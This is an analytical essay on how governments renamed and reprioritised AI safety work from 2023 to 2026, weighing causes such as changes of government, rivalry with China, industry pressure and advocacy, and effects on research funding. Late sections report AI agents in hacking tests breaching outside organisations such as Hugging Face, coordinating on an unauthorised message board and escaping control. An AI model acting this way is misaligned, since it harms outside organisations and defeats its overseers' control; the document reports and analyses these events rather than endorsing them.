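| Singapore | Safety; trustworthy, reliable and secure | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | S$50 million for the university centre that became the institute | Published new research priorities in July 2026 |
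| India | Safe and trusted AI | IndiaAI Safety Institute, January 2025 | About ₹205 million within the IndiaAI Mission | Hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 |

Canada's average of C$10 million a year is less than the American centre receives. India planned to spend about ₹104 billion on its whole AI mission over five years, of which the safe and trusted part is 0.2 percent. Singapore's sum dates from 2022, before the centre had its present role, and the money also covered other work on digital trust.

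Safety work has sometimes continued after a change in political tone. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the country would put less weight on warnings and regulation. The next month, Canada's AI safety institute joined Britain's Alignment Project.

Singapore still uses "safety" for subjects that American officials now put under "control". In July 2026, Singapore AISI published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list by international experts. One section covers assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and the subtitle refers to a "trustworthy, reliable and secure" AI ecosystem, so most of the competing terms appear on the title page. In separate guidance on AI agents, the country's digital regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and outside systems and to keep its actions traceable.

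South Korea's law regulates AI mainly by where people use it. OhmyNews lists ten high-impact areas, including healthcare, hiring and lending, and reports only about ten requests so far for an official ruling on whether a system belongs in one of them. The author complains that this approach fits agents poorly because an agent can move between areas. The same article reports that the country's safety institute has been working with Singapore on principles for managing agents, but that Korea has no national system for agents' identities and permissions.

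### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international summits changed names before the institutes did. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China was among the governments that signed its declaration. The next meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026.

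At the Paris summit, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, criticised Europe's rules for technology companies, and said AI should be free from ideological bias. Europeans at the summit were promoting growth too. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the €200 billion InvestAI plan there.

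The speech made Washington's position clear, but it can't explain the change in the summits' names, because France had settled on "Action" well before Vance took office. The organisers didn't abandon safety either. India made "safe and trusted AI" one of seven themes in Delhi, and the expert review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley was still called the International AI Safety Report in 2026. A summit's name indicates which subject the host wants in the headlines, but very little about what else is on the agenda.

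### The renamed network

Ten members, including the EU and the United States, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In their mission statement, they promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, including $7.2 million from South Korea.

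In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name reflects the group's "evolving priorities" and that Britain will coordinate the network. The announcement presents better measurement as a way to build public trust, which it calls vital to adoption, and doesn't mention preventing harm. MLex's headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, grouped the change with the British and American ones.

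The new name may be a fair description of work that hardly changed. The members had been comparing their test methods from the start, and they later met in Seoul to continue, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Methods for measuring what a model can do are useful to a safety researcher whatever the group is called. But "measurement" also covers testing whether a chatbot gives helpful answers in Korean, so the name would still fit if the members shifted their effort from dangerous abilities to product quality.

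### Shared changes and misleading translations

The Commission's plan, the network's announcement and Britain's assurance programme all justify safety work by its economic benefits. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, also argues that industry can develop well and sustainably only if *anquan* is at the core of its growth. Several governments are also concerned about AI agents. The American technology list of August 2026 includes agent identification, China's latest framework recommends it, and Singapore wants agents' actions to be traceable. These governments address similar topics under the terms "security", *anquan* and "trustworthy AI".

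Fewer governments retreated from responsible AI and fairness. Washington retreated furthest, while Britain narrowed its institute's remit and kept fairness work elsewhere. European law still requires protection against discrimination, and TC260 listed biased algorithms and social discrimination among its safety risks. The CAICT report of January 2026 has the same subtitle as China's 2019 principles, "developing responsible AI". Outside Britain and the United States, governments have mostly added new terms to the old ones.

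The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the usual Chinese name for Britain's AI Safety Institute could have stayed the same when it became the AI Security Institute. An English reader who compared Xinhua's 2024 report with TC260's own English title from 2025 might wrongly conclude that Beijing had moved from security to safety, the reverse of Britain's change.

"Trustworthy AI" can mislead even when the translation is accurate. In Europe, the term covers requirements such as fairness and human oversight. OhmyNews reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI in China's 2026 framework also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Both lists include human control, but a researcher with a European grant for trustworthy AI would not expect to work on sovereignty.

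"Control" raises a similar difficulty because the word doesn't specify who is in control. After American researchers warned that AI might kill everyone, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He plainly meant, at least in part, keeping AI under human control. Sheehan and Singer add that the Party also fears losing its own control over AI. Research on making an agent obey a stop command would help with both kinds of control, while a filter for political criticism would help only with the Party's.

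The OhmyNews author argues that the United States and China enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat, because the Chinese list includes American technology controls. If the two governments promised to reduce AI *anquan* risks, American officials might think they had agreed to discuss dangerous models, while Chinese officials could argue that the promise also covered the supply of chips.

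## Why the priorities change

Officials seldom explain why they have dropped a term from a priority list, so researchers have to infer the causes mostly from dates and wording. Common explanations are a change of government, rivalry with China, new AI capabilities and incidents, industry pressure, advocacy by outside experts, and tight budgets. The evidence is strongest for the change of government, at least for the terms that American officials removed in 2025. It is weakest for advocacy, although several groups have claimed credit.

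A fairer way to test a proposed cause is to ask in advance when it should change the priorities and what the change should contain, because almost any cause can be made to fit a change afterwards.

| Possible cause | When the wording should change | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Within months of a handover, and little in between | Terms linked to the previous government go first |
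| Rivalry with China | After a visible Chinese advance | More about adversaries and foreign models |
| Capabilities and incidents | Soon after people learn of a new ability or accident | New entries match the danger that appeared |
| Industry pressure | After companies lobby | Fewer duties, while tools that companies already use survive |
| Advocacy and expert advice | After a proposal reaches the drafters | Distinctive details of the proposal appear |
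| Tight budgets | Around budget decisions | Shorter lists and cheaper tasks |

### The change of government in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Within about six months, NIST had reportedly told its partners to drop the term "responsible AI", NSF had begun cancelling grants, the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute, and the White House had told NIST to revise its risk framework. The timing and the choice of terms fit a change of government very well.

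Party alone doesn't explain the changes, because the first Trump administration endorsed "trustworthy AI" in 2019. New America, a think tank, argued in early 2025 that Biden had built on foundations from Trump's first term, and it asked the new administration to preserve them. But by then "trustworthy" was in the title of Biden's main AI order, and Trump's coalition had changed too. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House after drafting the AI Action Plan, said on the AI law podcast *Scaling Laws* that many conservatives distrusted the large technology companies because of how those companies had treated Trump in his first term (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025).

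Alan Rozenshtein, one of the hosts, said the July 2025 order against "woke AI" seemed to have two authors. The opening was a sharp attack on diversity programmes, while the instructions that followed were much more restrained. Ball agreed in part. If Rozenshtein was right, some of the new vocabulary was meant for a political audience, and the wording changed more than the instructions.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this kind of break in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, policy stays stable for long periods because a small community of officials and experts controls an issue and shares a favourable picture of it. It changes suddenly when outsiders spread a different picture or move the decision to an office that the community doesn't control.

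"Trustworthy AI" fits this account. From 2019, NIST, NSF and their university partners developed the idea together and presented trust as a way to get people to adopt AI. In 2025 politicians called the same vocabulary a cover for censorship, and the White House and the commerce secretary took over decisions that specialists had been making. The ten industry groups that defended NIST's framework in 2026 behaved much as the theory predicts, since they belonged to the old community and had invested in its work.

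Changes of government don't explain the technology lists well. Officials changed the safety wording in each of the three editions after 2020, including twice under Biden, so there was no long stable period for a new government to interrupt. The second Trump administration dropped interpretability from its budget memo after only ten months. In Britain, the Labour government kept the name "AI Safety Institute" for its first seven months in office, then changed it.

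### Rivalry with China

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford (2025) describes a policy that treats winning the race with China as essential to national security. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) told Congress that America's comfortable lead of 2020 had narrowed significantly by 2024.

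The dates make it hard to say that a Chinese advance prompted the plan. The obvious candidate is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek released it on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office. He ordered the plan three days later, before alarm over the model drove down American technology shares.

R1 is a better explanation for one of CAISI's new tasks, assessing foreign AI systems, because both the timing and the subject fit. The Commerce Department gave the centre this task in June 2025, and it had not been among the institute's founding duties.

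Rivalry is less useful for explaining the choice of safety terms, because people who want very different policies appeal to it. Stanford HAI, a university institute, cited China's investment when it asked for more federal research money, including for robustness and interpretability, while the White House cites the race when it argues against regulation. In the conversation that Frazier and colleagues published, Ball said politicians fall back on China because "we can't agree on anything else", and that Democrats had done the same.

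### What companies asked for

The White House invited public comments on the Action Plan in February 2025. For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of the submissions closely and used a language model to sort the rest. Companies generally wanted light regulation, and many wanted a single federal standard in place of state laws. Few argued for safety measures. The main exception was Anthropic, which asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to require tests if there was evidence that models threatened national security.

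The final plan gave companies much of this. It imposed no new safety duties on them and proposed to limit federal AI funding for states whose rules hindered it. Anthropic saw the institute survive but did not get compulsory tests. However, the White House went against large companies when it ordered NIST to rewrite part of its risk framework, which Microsoft and IBM had treated as a basis for AI governance. Industry pressure is therefore a good explanation for what the government doesn't demand of companies, but it doesn't explain the removal of fairness well.

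The sorting method also shows why industry pressure is hard to separate from rivalry with China. Carvão and colleagues told the language model to apply the label "National Security Hawk" to any comment that stressed American leadership against foreign competitors, even if it also discussed managing risks. A company's comment calling for safety tests so that American models would outsell Chinese ones would get that label, though the model could add a second. In a trial with two language models, the labels for outlooks like this one matched about 85 percent of the time.

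### Tight budgets

Lack of money shaped the drafting of the Action Plan. Ball said that the drafters did not ask agencies to reallocate their budgets and adjusted some tasks to fit the available staff and funds. That helps explain why the passage on interpretability recommends a hackathon and a DARPA programme without a sum attached. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* warned that the plan would "remain aspirational" without money, staff and clear timelines.

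Budgets might also explain why the White House left AI safety out of its memo for fiscal 2028, which steered agencies away from fields with plenty of private capital. But the same reasoning can also support including safety. Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that in April 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a research strategy on areas that industry would probably neglect because they lacked "immediate commercial returns". DARPA has used nearly the same argument in favour of safety research. Even if a shortage of money shortens the list of priorities, officials still have to decide which topics companies will neglect.

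The administration also partly chose the shortage, since the president had asked for deep cuts at NSF. Budgets are therefore not a wholly separate cause from the change of government.

### Advocacy and the AI Action Plan

The White House received 10,068 responses to its consultation, according to NITRD, the federal office that published them. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, found that about 93 percent came from individuals. Most of those were short and hostile to AI, and about 95 percent concerned copyright. Copyright would have been the plan's main subject if officials had set priorities by the number of responses on each topic.

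IFP also identified 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. One of the submissions was from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). When the plan was released, MacKenzie wrote in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that it included several proposals the group had shared with the administration, among them research on interpretability and control. The table compares the group's comment with the plan.

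| Subject | The group's comment, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models | Wants reliable systems that "stay under human control"; its section on reliability doesn't mention interpretability | A DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Testing models | The AI Safety Institute should assess biological and cyber dangers, and foreign models such as R1 | CAISI should evaluate models for national security risks |
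| Incidents | A confidential channel for developers to report dangerous behaviour | Federal capacity to respond to incidents |
| Synthetic DNA | Keep and strengthen the screening of orders and customers | Require federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen both |
| Chip exports | Keep and strengthen Biden's rule on exports | Stronger controls, though the administration had abandoned Biden's rule in May |
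| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report dangers | Not among the proposals the group said the plan contained |

The subjects overlap a good deal, but the details often differ. For example, a channel for reporting incidents isn't the same as a team that responds to them. The closest match is on synthetic DNA, but there the group was asking the government to keep an existing policy, so both texts may come from that policy. MacKenzie's claim about interpretability has little support in the comment, though the group could have raised the subject with officials another way.

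The Federation of American Scientists was more careful. It wrote that the plan's proposals on scientific datasets and on using AI to find new materials "echo" its own, and that a planned toolbox for buying AI "closely mirrors" another of its proposals. On interpretability, it said only that it had supplied a roadmap. That roadmap included shared benchmarks, a public collection of techniques, and agreements with companies to test important systems. The White House took up interpretability but chose different methods, except for a hackathon that loosely resembles the proposed testing.

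### Why matching words prove little

With thousands of recommendations on file, some would match the plan by chance. Suppose each of the 721 organisations had only a 1 percent chance of proposing something like a particular item in the plan, and that they wrote independently. The probability that at least one did so is

1 − 0.99^721 ≈ 99.9%

and on average about seven would. All seven could truthfully point to a match even if nobody in the White House had opened their submissions. Real submissions aren't independent, since think tanks read each other's work, but this makes it even harder to know whom to credit. IFP found groups of recommendations asking for interpretability research and for DARPA money to make AI more robust and explainable. It found others asking for standard ways to buy AI, so the toolbox had several possible parents too.

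Drafters and advocates may also have drawn on the same earlier work. In December 2024, before the consultation, a bipartisan House task force published 89 recommendations. The House Science Committee (2026) says many of them fit the later plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* acknowledges that many of the plan's provisions belong to an emerging bipartisan consensus. If so, the group helped to express a consensus, and it is very hard to show that its advocacy changed the plan.

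A government's wording can also influence what advocates write, because people who want something from a government tend to borrow its language. Americans for Responsible Innovation arranged its comment under national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness, the three aims in Trump's January order. Advocates are also more likely to publicise their successes than their failures.

Better evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a meeting, or an unusual detail that started with one group. The Federation of American Scientists' best example is an unusual detail, although it has nothing to do with safety. The plan backs "Focused Research Organizations", temporary teams that tackle one scientific problem too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. The Federation published its first paper on the idea in 2020, and the name is distinctive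 enough that the drafters probably didn't invent it independently.

In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from after he left the White House, Ball said some comments from the consultation had been extremely useful, such as those on power for data centres. But he had done most of his research before joining, and the plan was about 75 percent in its final form by late April 2025, only six weeks after the consultation closed. He also told Frazier and colleagues that the White House had turned down many great ideas from the comments to keep the plan short. Advocates therefore probably had their best chance of influencing Ball through work he read before he took the job.

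John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a theory of why such timing matters. Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when all three briefly come together, which he called a policy window. What he called policy entrepreneurs are people who keep a solution ready and attach it to a problem when the window opens.

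For interpretability and control, the problem was that the military couldn't rely on unpredictable systems in high-stakes work. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* highlights this reason in its summary. The policies were ready, since DARPA and NSF had already run related programmes. The politics came from a new president who had revoked his predecessor's policy and given his staff 180 days to replace it. Ball resembles a policy entrepreneur, and he advised others to look for ideas that get different people "rowing in the same direction". Interpretability is such an idea, because a general and a safety researcher can both want it. In 2025, research on fairness also had a problem to address and policies ready, but it lacked political support.

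Kingdon's theory does less to explain why interpretability disappeared from the next budget memo. The problem remained, the proposals were still available, and the same two officials signed both memos. Saying that the policy window had closed describes the change without explaining it.

The three orders that Trump signed with the plan are a clue to how much he valued each part of it. They dealt with "woke AI", permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that the orders bound federal agencies, while the plan did not. The research that safety advocates welcomed was only in the plan, so agencies could ignore it.

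### What came before the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA in charge of deciding which models need special review. Public reports of that summer's AI break-ins can't have prompted the order, because the first ones came in July. Some of the break-ins had already happened when he signed it. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April, but Anthropic disclosed this only on July 30. Officials could have learned of the breaches privately, though there is no public evidence that they did.

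New capabilities are a more likely cause. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a new model as a "High" cybersecurity risk at launch for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. In May the British institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that progress on its hacking tasks was outpacing the earlier trend. Trump had an earlier version of the order ready to sign on May 21. The order's content also fits this explanation, since its tests cover only what models can do in cyber operations. Industry pressure, or at least the objections of Trump's former adviser David Sacks, may then have softened the order.

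The order is a good case to examine with securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state, and an audience accepts this as grounds for measures outside normal politics. Until the audience accepts it, the attempt is only a "securitizing move". They were wary of the process because it takes decisions out of open debate.

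The order gave an intelligence agency decisions about advanced models, much as securitization theory would predict, but it kept the process voluntary. The administration came closer to an exceptional measure when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model. Britain's renaming of its institute hardly counts as securitization, since ministers adopted the word "security" without giving the institute any exceptional powers.

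### The break-ins and the White House's response

On July 16, 2026 the software company Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

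The budget memo without any safety terms is dated July 21, so its text was almost certainly final before the news broke. The August technology list is more ambiguous. Its entry on identifying and authenticating AI agents matches the danger, but the White House gave no reason for adding it, and DARPA had already written in June about agents that get out of control. "Interpretability and control" had been in the Action Plan a year earlier.

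The incidents had a clearer effect on how the White House dealt with companies. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. About two weeks earlier, Axios had reported Trump's view that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

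The break-ins can explain why he wanted something to sign, but much of its content may have come from the companies. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to them. The accord's external auditors resemble these evaluators. The companies were frightened by their own models, or wanted to head off stricter rules, or both. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models by September 25, which suggests that the fear was at least partly real.

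In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Brooks names three other members in *The Super Intelligence Force* (2026): the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, public interest groups, religious organisations and consumers. Its members are expected to report to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four comes from NIST, NSF or the White House science office, so the force doesn't seem meant to choose research topics.

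Brooks, a consultant, says the force is important because AI is merging with quantum computing, robotics and biotechnology. The timing fits the incidents, the accord and the companies' appeals equally well. None of the six causes explains the term "super intelligence", which NIST had also adopted by October. The president's taste alone may explain it.

In August 2025 Ball had predicted that some kind of crisis would shape the politics of AI, but his examples were sexualised chatbots and rising electricity prices. Governments also have plenty of choice in how they respond to an incident. After the same summer, Trump obtained signatures, while British ministers promised their institute £120 million and set up a unit for "rogue" agents.

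### Ranking the causes

For changes in the safety terms and the policies around them, the evidence supports this order:

1. **Change of government.** The dates fit closely, and officials openly rejected their predecessors' policy. It explains what Americans removed in 2025 much better than what they added.
2. **Capabilities and incidents.** These fit the timing of the June 2026 order and the measures that autumn. Their effect on lists of research topics is doubtful.
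3. **Industry pressure.** Companies got voluntary arrangements again and again, but failed to protect the risk framework.
4. **Rivalry with China.** Officials mention it constantly, yet only the testing of foreign models clearly follows a Chinese advance.
5. **Tight budgets.** They probably affected how long the lists were and how cheap the tasks, with little sign that they decided which safety terms survived.
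6. **Advocacy and expert advice.** Ball confirmed that some comments helped him, but no public record connects a particular submission to the words on interpretability and control.

Advocacy comes last because it leaves few traces. A phone call to the right adviser may matter more than a 20-page comment, but outsiders wouldn't know about the call. Ball's account also suggests that experts can have a great deal of influence when a president hires one of them.

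In several cases the causes can't be separated. Trump's return and DeepSeek's release of R1 fell on the same day, so almost everything the administration did in 2025 came after both. CAISI's work on foreign models followed R1, the change of government and a request from Americans for Responsible Innovation. In September 2026 the incidents and the companies' appeals came so close together that the accord might not have happened if either had been missing. Britain is a partial check, because its government dropped bias from the institute's remit in February 2025 without a recent election. But its ministers were also watching Washington, where Trump had been back in office for less than a month and Vance had just given his Paris speech.

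## What the wording does to research and evaluation

When a funder changes its vocabulary, researchers can respond without changing their research. Suppose a university group has spent five years checking whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly, and its funder starts asking for interpretability. The group might describe its old work as a way to make hiring models understandable (relabelling), or drop hiring and study the inner workings of language models (redirection). Or the funder might turn the group down and fund people who already study language models (replacement). All three look alike in a list of grant titles, because fewer titles mention fairness and more mention interpretability.

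| Response | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Relabelling | The project's description changes, but its datasets, code and experiments stay the same |
| Redirection | The same researchers' experiments and papers move towards the new topic, further than those of similar researchers who didn't get the grant |
| Replacement | Award records show new names, and their earlier work was already on the new topic |

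### The price of changing direction

The best general evidence on redirecting research comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each call.

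Myers wanted to know how much money it takes to make a scientist answer a call that is further from their usual work. He measured the distance by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers, using a similarity score that medical librarians use to find related articles. For documents a and b, the score is

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

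Here f(j) is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j, x) depends on how often the topic appears in document x. Two documents score highly if the same rare topics appear often in both.

Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation on this scale takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. In the working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change "qualitatively small". His online appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. Those two projects differ by about one standard deviation, though most outsiders would say they belonged to the same field.

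*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30 percent change in direction. That is much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) explains that money matters much less than familiarity when scientists decide whether to apply.

Winning a grant changed what scientists worked on. Myers compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

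The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A team with a one-in-five chance of a $3 million award from DARPA's AI Forge programme therefore has expected funding of $600,000. If AI researchers were as reluctant to change topics as medical researchers, AI Forge would mostly attract groups that already worked close to its topics. They are probably less reluctant, because they can often use the same computers, while a biologist who changes fields may need new instruments that cost more than $100,000 each. But nobody seems to have repeated Myers's estimate for AI.

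Funding people already close to the topic isn't necessarily a waste. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue targeted research grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost of such research.

The topic can also change before scientists see the call. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus. NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", but the call also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria, so a scientist could have answered it without working on Zika.

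### Nanotechnology and other useful words

The best-known case of relabelling is nanotechnology, which means engineering matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Governments began spending heavily on it around 2000. An insider's account in Slate (2016) quotes a colleague who called the word "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Some scientists privately admitted to the writer that the word was a convenient label for what they had been doing for years.

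Jones, a nanotechnology researcher who also advised a national funding agency, has written about whether enthusiasm for nanotechnology changed how science is funded, though he warns that his observations aren't a systematic study. In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he considers what would happen if putting "nano" in an application doomed it, and his first reaction was that nothing would change. These accounts are good evidence that relabelling happens, but they don't reliably show how often. In Ireland, where officials reorganised research around nanotechnology from the late 1990s, the physical boundaries between laboratories changed more than how the scientists thought.

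There are better numbers for the vocabulary of diversity and equity. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, searched NIH grants for words the agency later began to screen for. The share of new awards containing at least one rose from 6.4 percent in fiscal 2015 to 15.8 percent in fiscal 2024. The same lead investigators used the words more over time, so the rise doesn't only reflect NIH funding different people. That fits relabelling, though some investigators may have changed their aims. Some of the research that seemed to disappear when officials turned against these words may therefore have been less distinctive than its abstracts suggested.

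*Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* tracks boastful adjectives in medical research. Two investigators separately read a sample of each adjective's uses in their sentences, and the adjective counted as hype only if both judged more than 30 percent of those uses promotional. Anyone counting "control" in AI grants would need a similar check.

### What researchers did when words became risky

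In 2003 members of Congress attacked a group of NIH grants, many of them on sexuality and HIV, as a waste of money. NIH defended the grants and none lost funding. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 of the scientists and interviewed 30. About half said they now removed controversial words from their applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs. By their own account, about twice as many scientists changed their wording as dropped topics. Having just been through a public attack, they may also have reacted more strongly than colleagues who only read about it.

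The 2025 dispute left better records. That March, NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" (on diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from awards that didn't support DEI activities. Xie and colleagues followed 37,790 continuing awards through the reviews. Of 5,461 summaries that had contained a screened word, 39.7 percent had none a year later, compared with 0.08 percent the year before.

NIH also uses software to sort grants into spending categories based on their text. Among still-funded projects that it had previously labelled as minority health research, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries kept the label, compared with only 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. In the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed, spending labelled as minority health research fell by $553.7 million. About a fifth of that fall came from projects that kept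 their grants but no longer named a racial or ethnic group and lost the label.

It is harder to say whether the research changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects where the name of a group had been removed. In 49 the edit had recast an aim, outcome or other part of the study, and in 20 it had changed only the wording. But a summary can change more than the work it describes, so Xie and colleagues checked the projects' clinical trials, whose public entries NIH's reviewers hadn't edited. Of 45 linked trials that had named the group in their rules for who could join, 7 stopped naming it, compared with 5 of 105 where the summary was unchanged. This hints that some research was redirected, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

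Editing words wasn't enough to protect research on sexual and gender minorities. An outside tracker listed 46.7 percent of awards naming these groups as terminated at some point, compared with 4.8 percent of all awards, although NIH may have reinstated most of the terminated awards. Terminations can lead to other work being funded instead, but the study didn't trace who got the money next, so it can't show whether that happened.

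Pressure can also reach people who aren't asking for a grant. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examined 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. It compared economists at American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those at universities that depend on it less. After early 2025, papers from the more dependent universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely, relative to papers from the others, to use officially disfavoured words about gender, race or the environment.

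About half of that drop came from papers whose main question concerned those subjects, which looks more like researchers changing topics than relabelling their work. The drop also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal money, so Rohner and colleagues suspect self-censorship. The result is somewhat fragile, because the drop was about half as large and no longer statistically significant when they tracked individual authors and classified them only by their own university.

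No published study appears to compare AI grant abstracts from before and after the vocabulary changes of 2025 and 2026. The closest study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), used language models to classify 69,290 AI papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, overtaking that of ethics, as the number of safety papers grew from about 35 a year to about 1,290.

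Eleven percent of safety papers mention direct harms to society, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva argues that political influence and money helped safety to crowd out ethics, but the count includes no funding data with which to test that. Chatbots also became far more capable in those years, which would have drawn researchers to safety whatever governments called it. Most of the growth came before American officials stopped using the word "safety", and papers accepted in 2025 often describe work from the year before.

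The NIH study would be a good model for a proper test in AI. Researchers could take fairness grants that were running in 2024, compare successive versions of their summaries, and look at the code and datasets the projects released.

### An old question beside a new one

The new vocabulary comes with different research questions. One of AI Forge's challenges is to explain why an AI agent took a particular series of actions, which DARPA contrasts with the older problem of explaining a single output. The table shows this challenge next to a typical question about fairness.

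| | Fairness question | AI Forge question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the hiring model reject this applicant, and would it have rejected a younger one? | Why did the helicopter maintenance agent cancel a hangar booking? |
| What researchers study | One decision, repeated over many applicants | The agent's goals, plans, use of tools and changes to its memory |
| User | The applicant, or an auditor acting for applicants | The operator |
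| Harm | Discrimination | The agent departs from what its operator intended |
| Success | People can measure the age gap and challenge the decision | The operator can trace the cause and audit the whole sequence |

The newer question needs different experiments. Suppose an agent misread a date on Monday and saved the mistake to its memory. On Wednesday it built a plan around that date, and on Friday it cancelled a booking. Friday's decision would look sensible on its own. DARPA wants tools that propose testable explanations once a monitor detects a problem. To test whether Monday's note caused the cancellation, researchers could replay the week many times with the wrong date and many times with the right one, since agents don't behave identically every time. If the agent cancelled the booking in 60 of 100 replays with the wrong date and 3 of 100 with the right one, the note was almost certainly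 the cause.

A fairness researcher would find some of this familiar, since auditors also test for age discrimination by changing one fact and running the system again. The method could therefore move to the new programme fairly easily, but the applicant is harder to fit in. Suppose a recruiting agent always contacts younger candidates first because its operator told it to favour recent graduates. The agent hasn't departed from the operator's intent, so the monitor wouldn't flag it. A group that moved from the old question to the new one might keep much of its software but stop studying what happens to applicants.

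### What the institutes published

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) treats the renaming of the British and American institutes as part of a "verification retreat". The paper argues that checking for catastrophic risks before release is no longer governments' main public concern, though it accepts that each name change had its own cause. It also describes a shift at Google DeepMind towards more practical interpretability research, with Anthropic as a counterexample. If the paper is right about that shift, companies can change their research priorities without a government changing its wording first.

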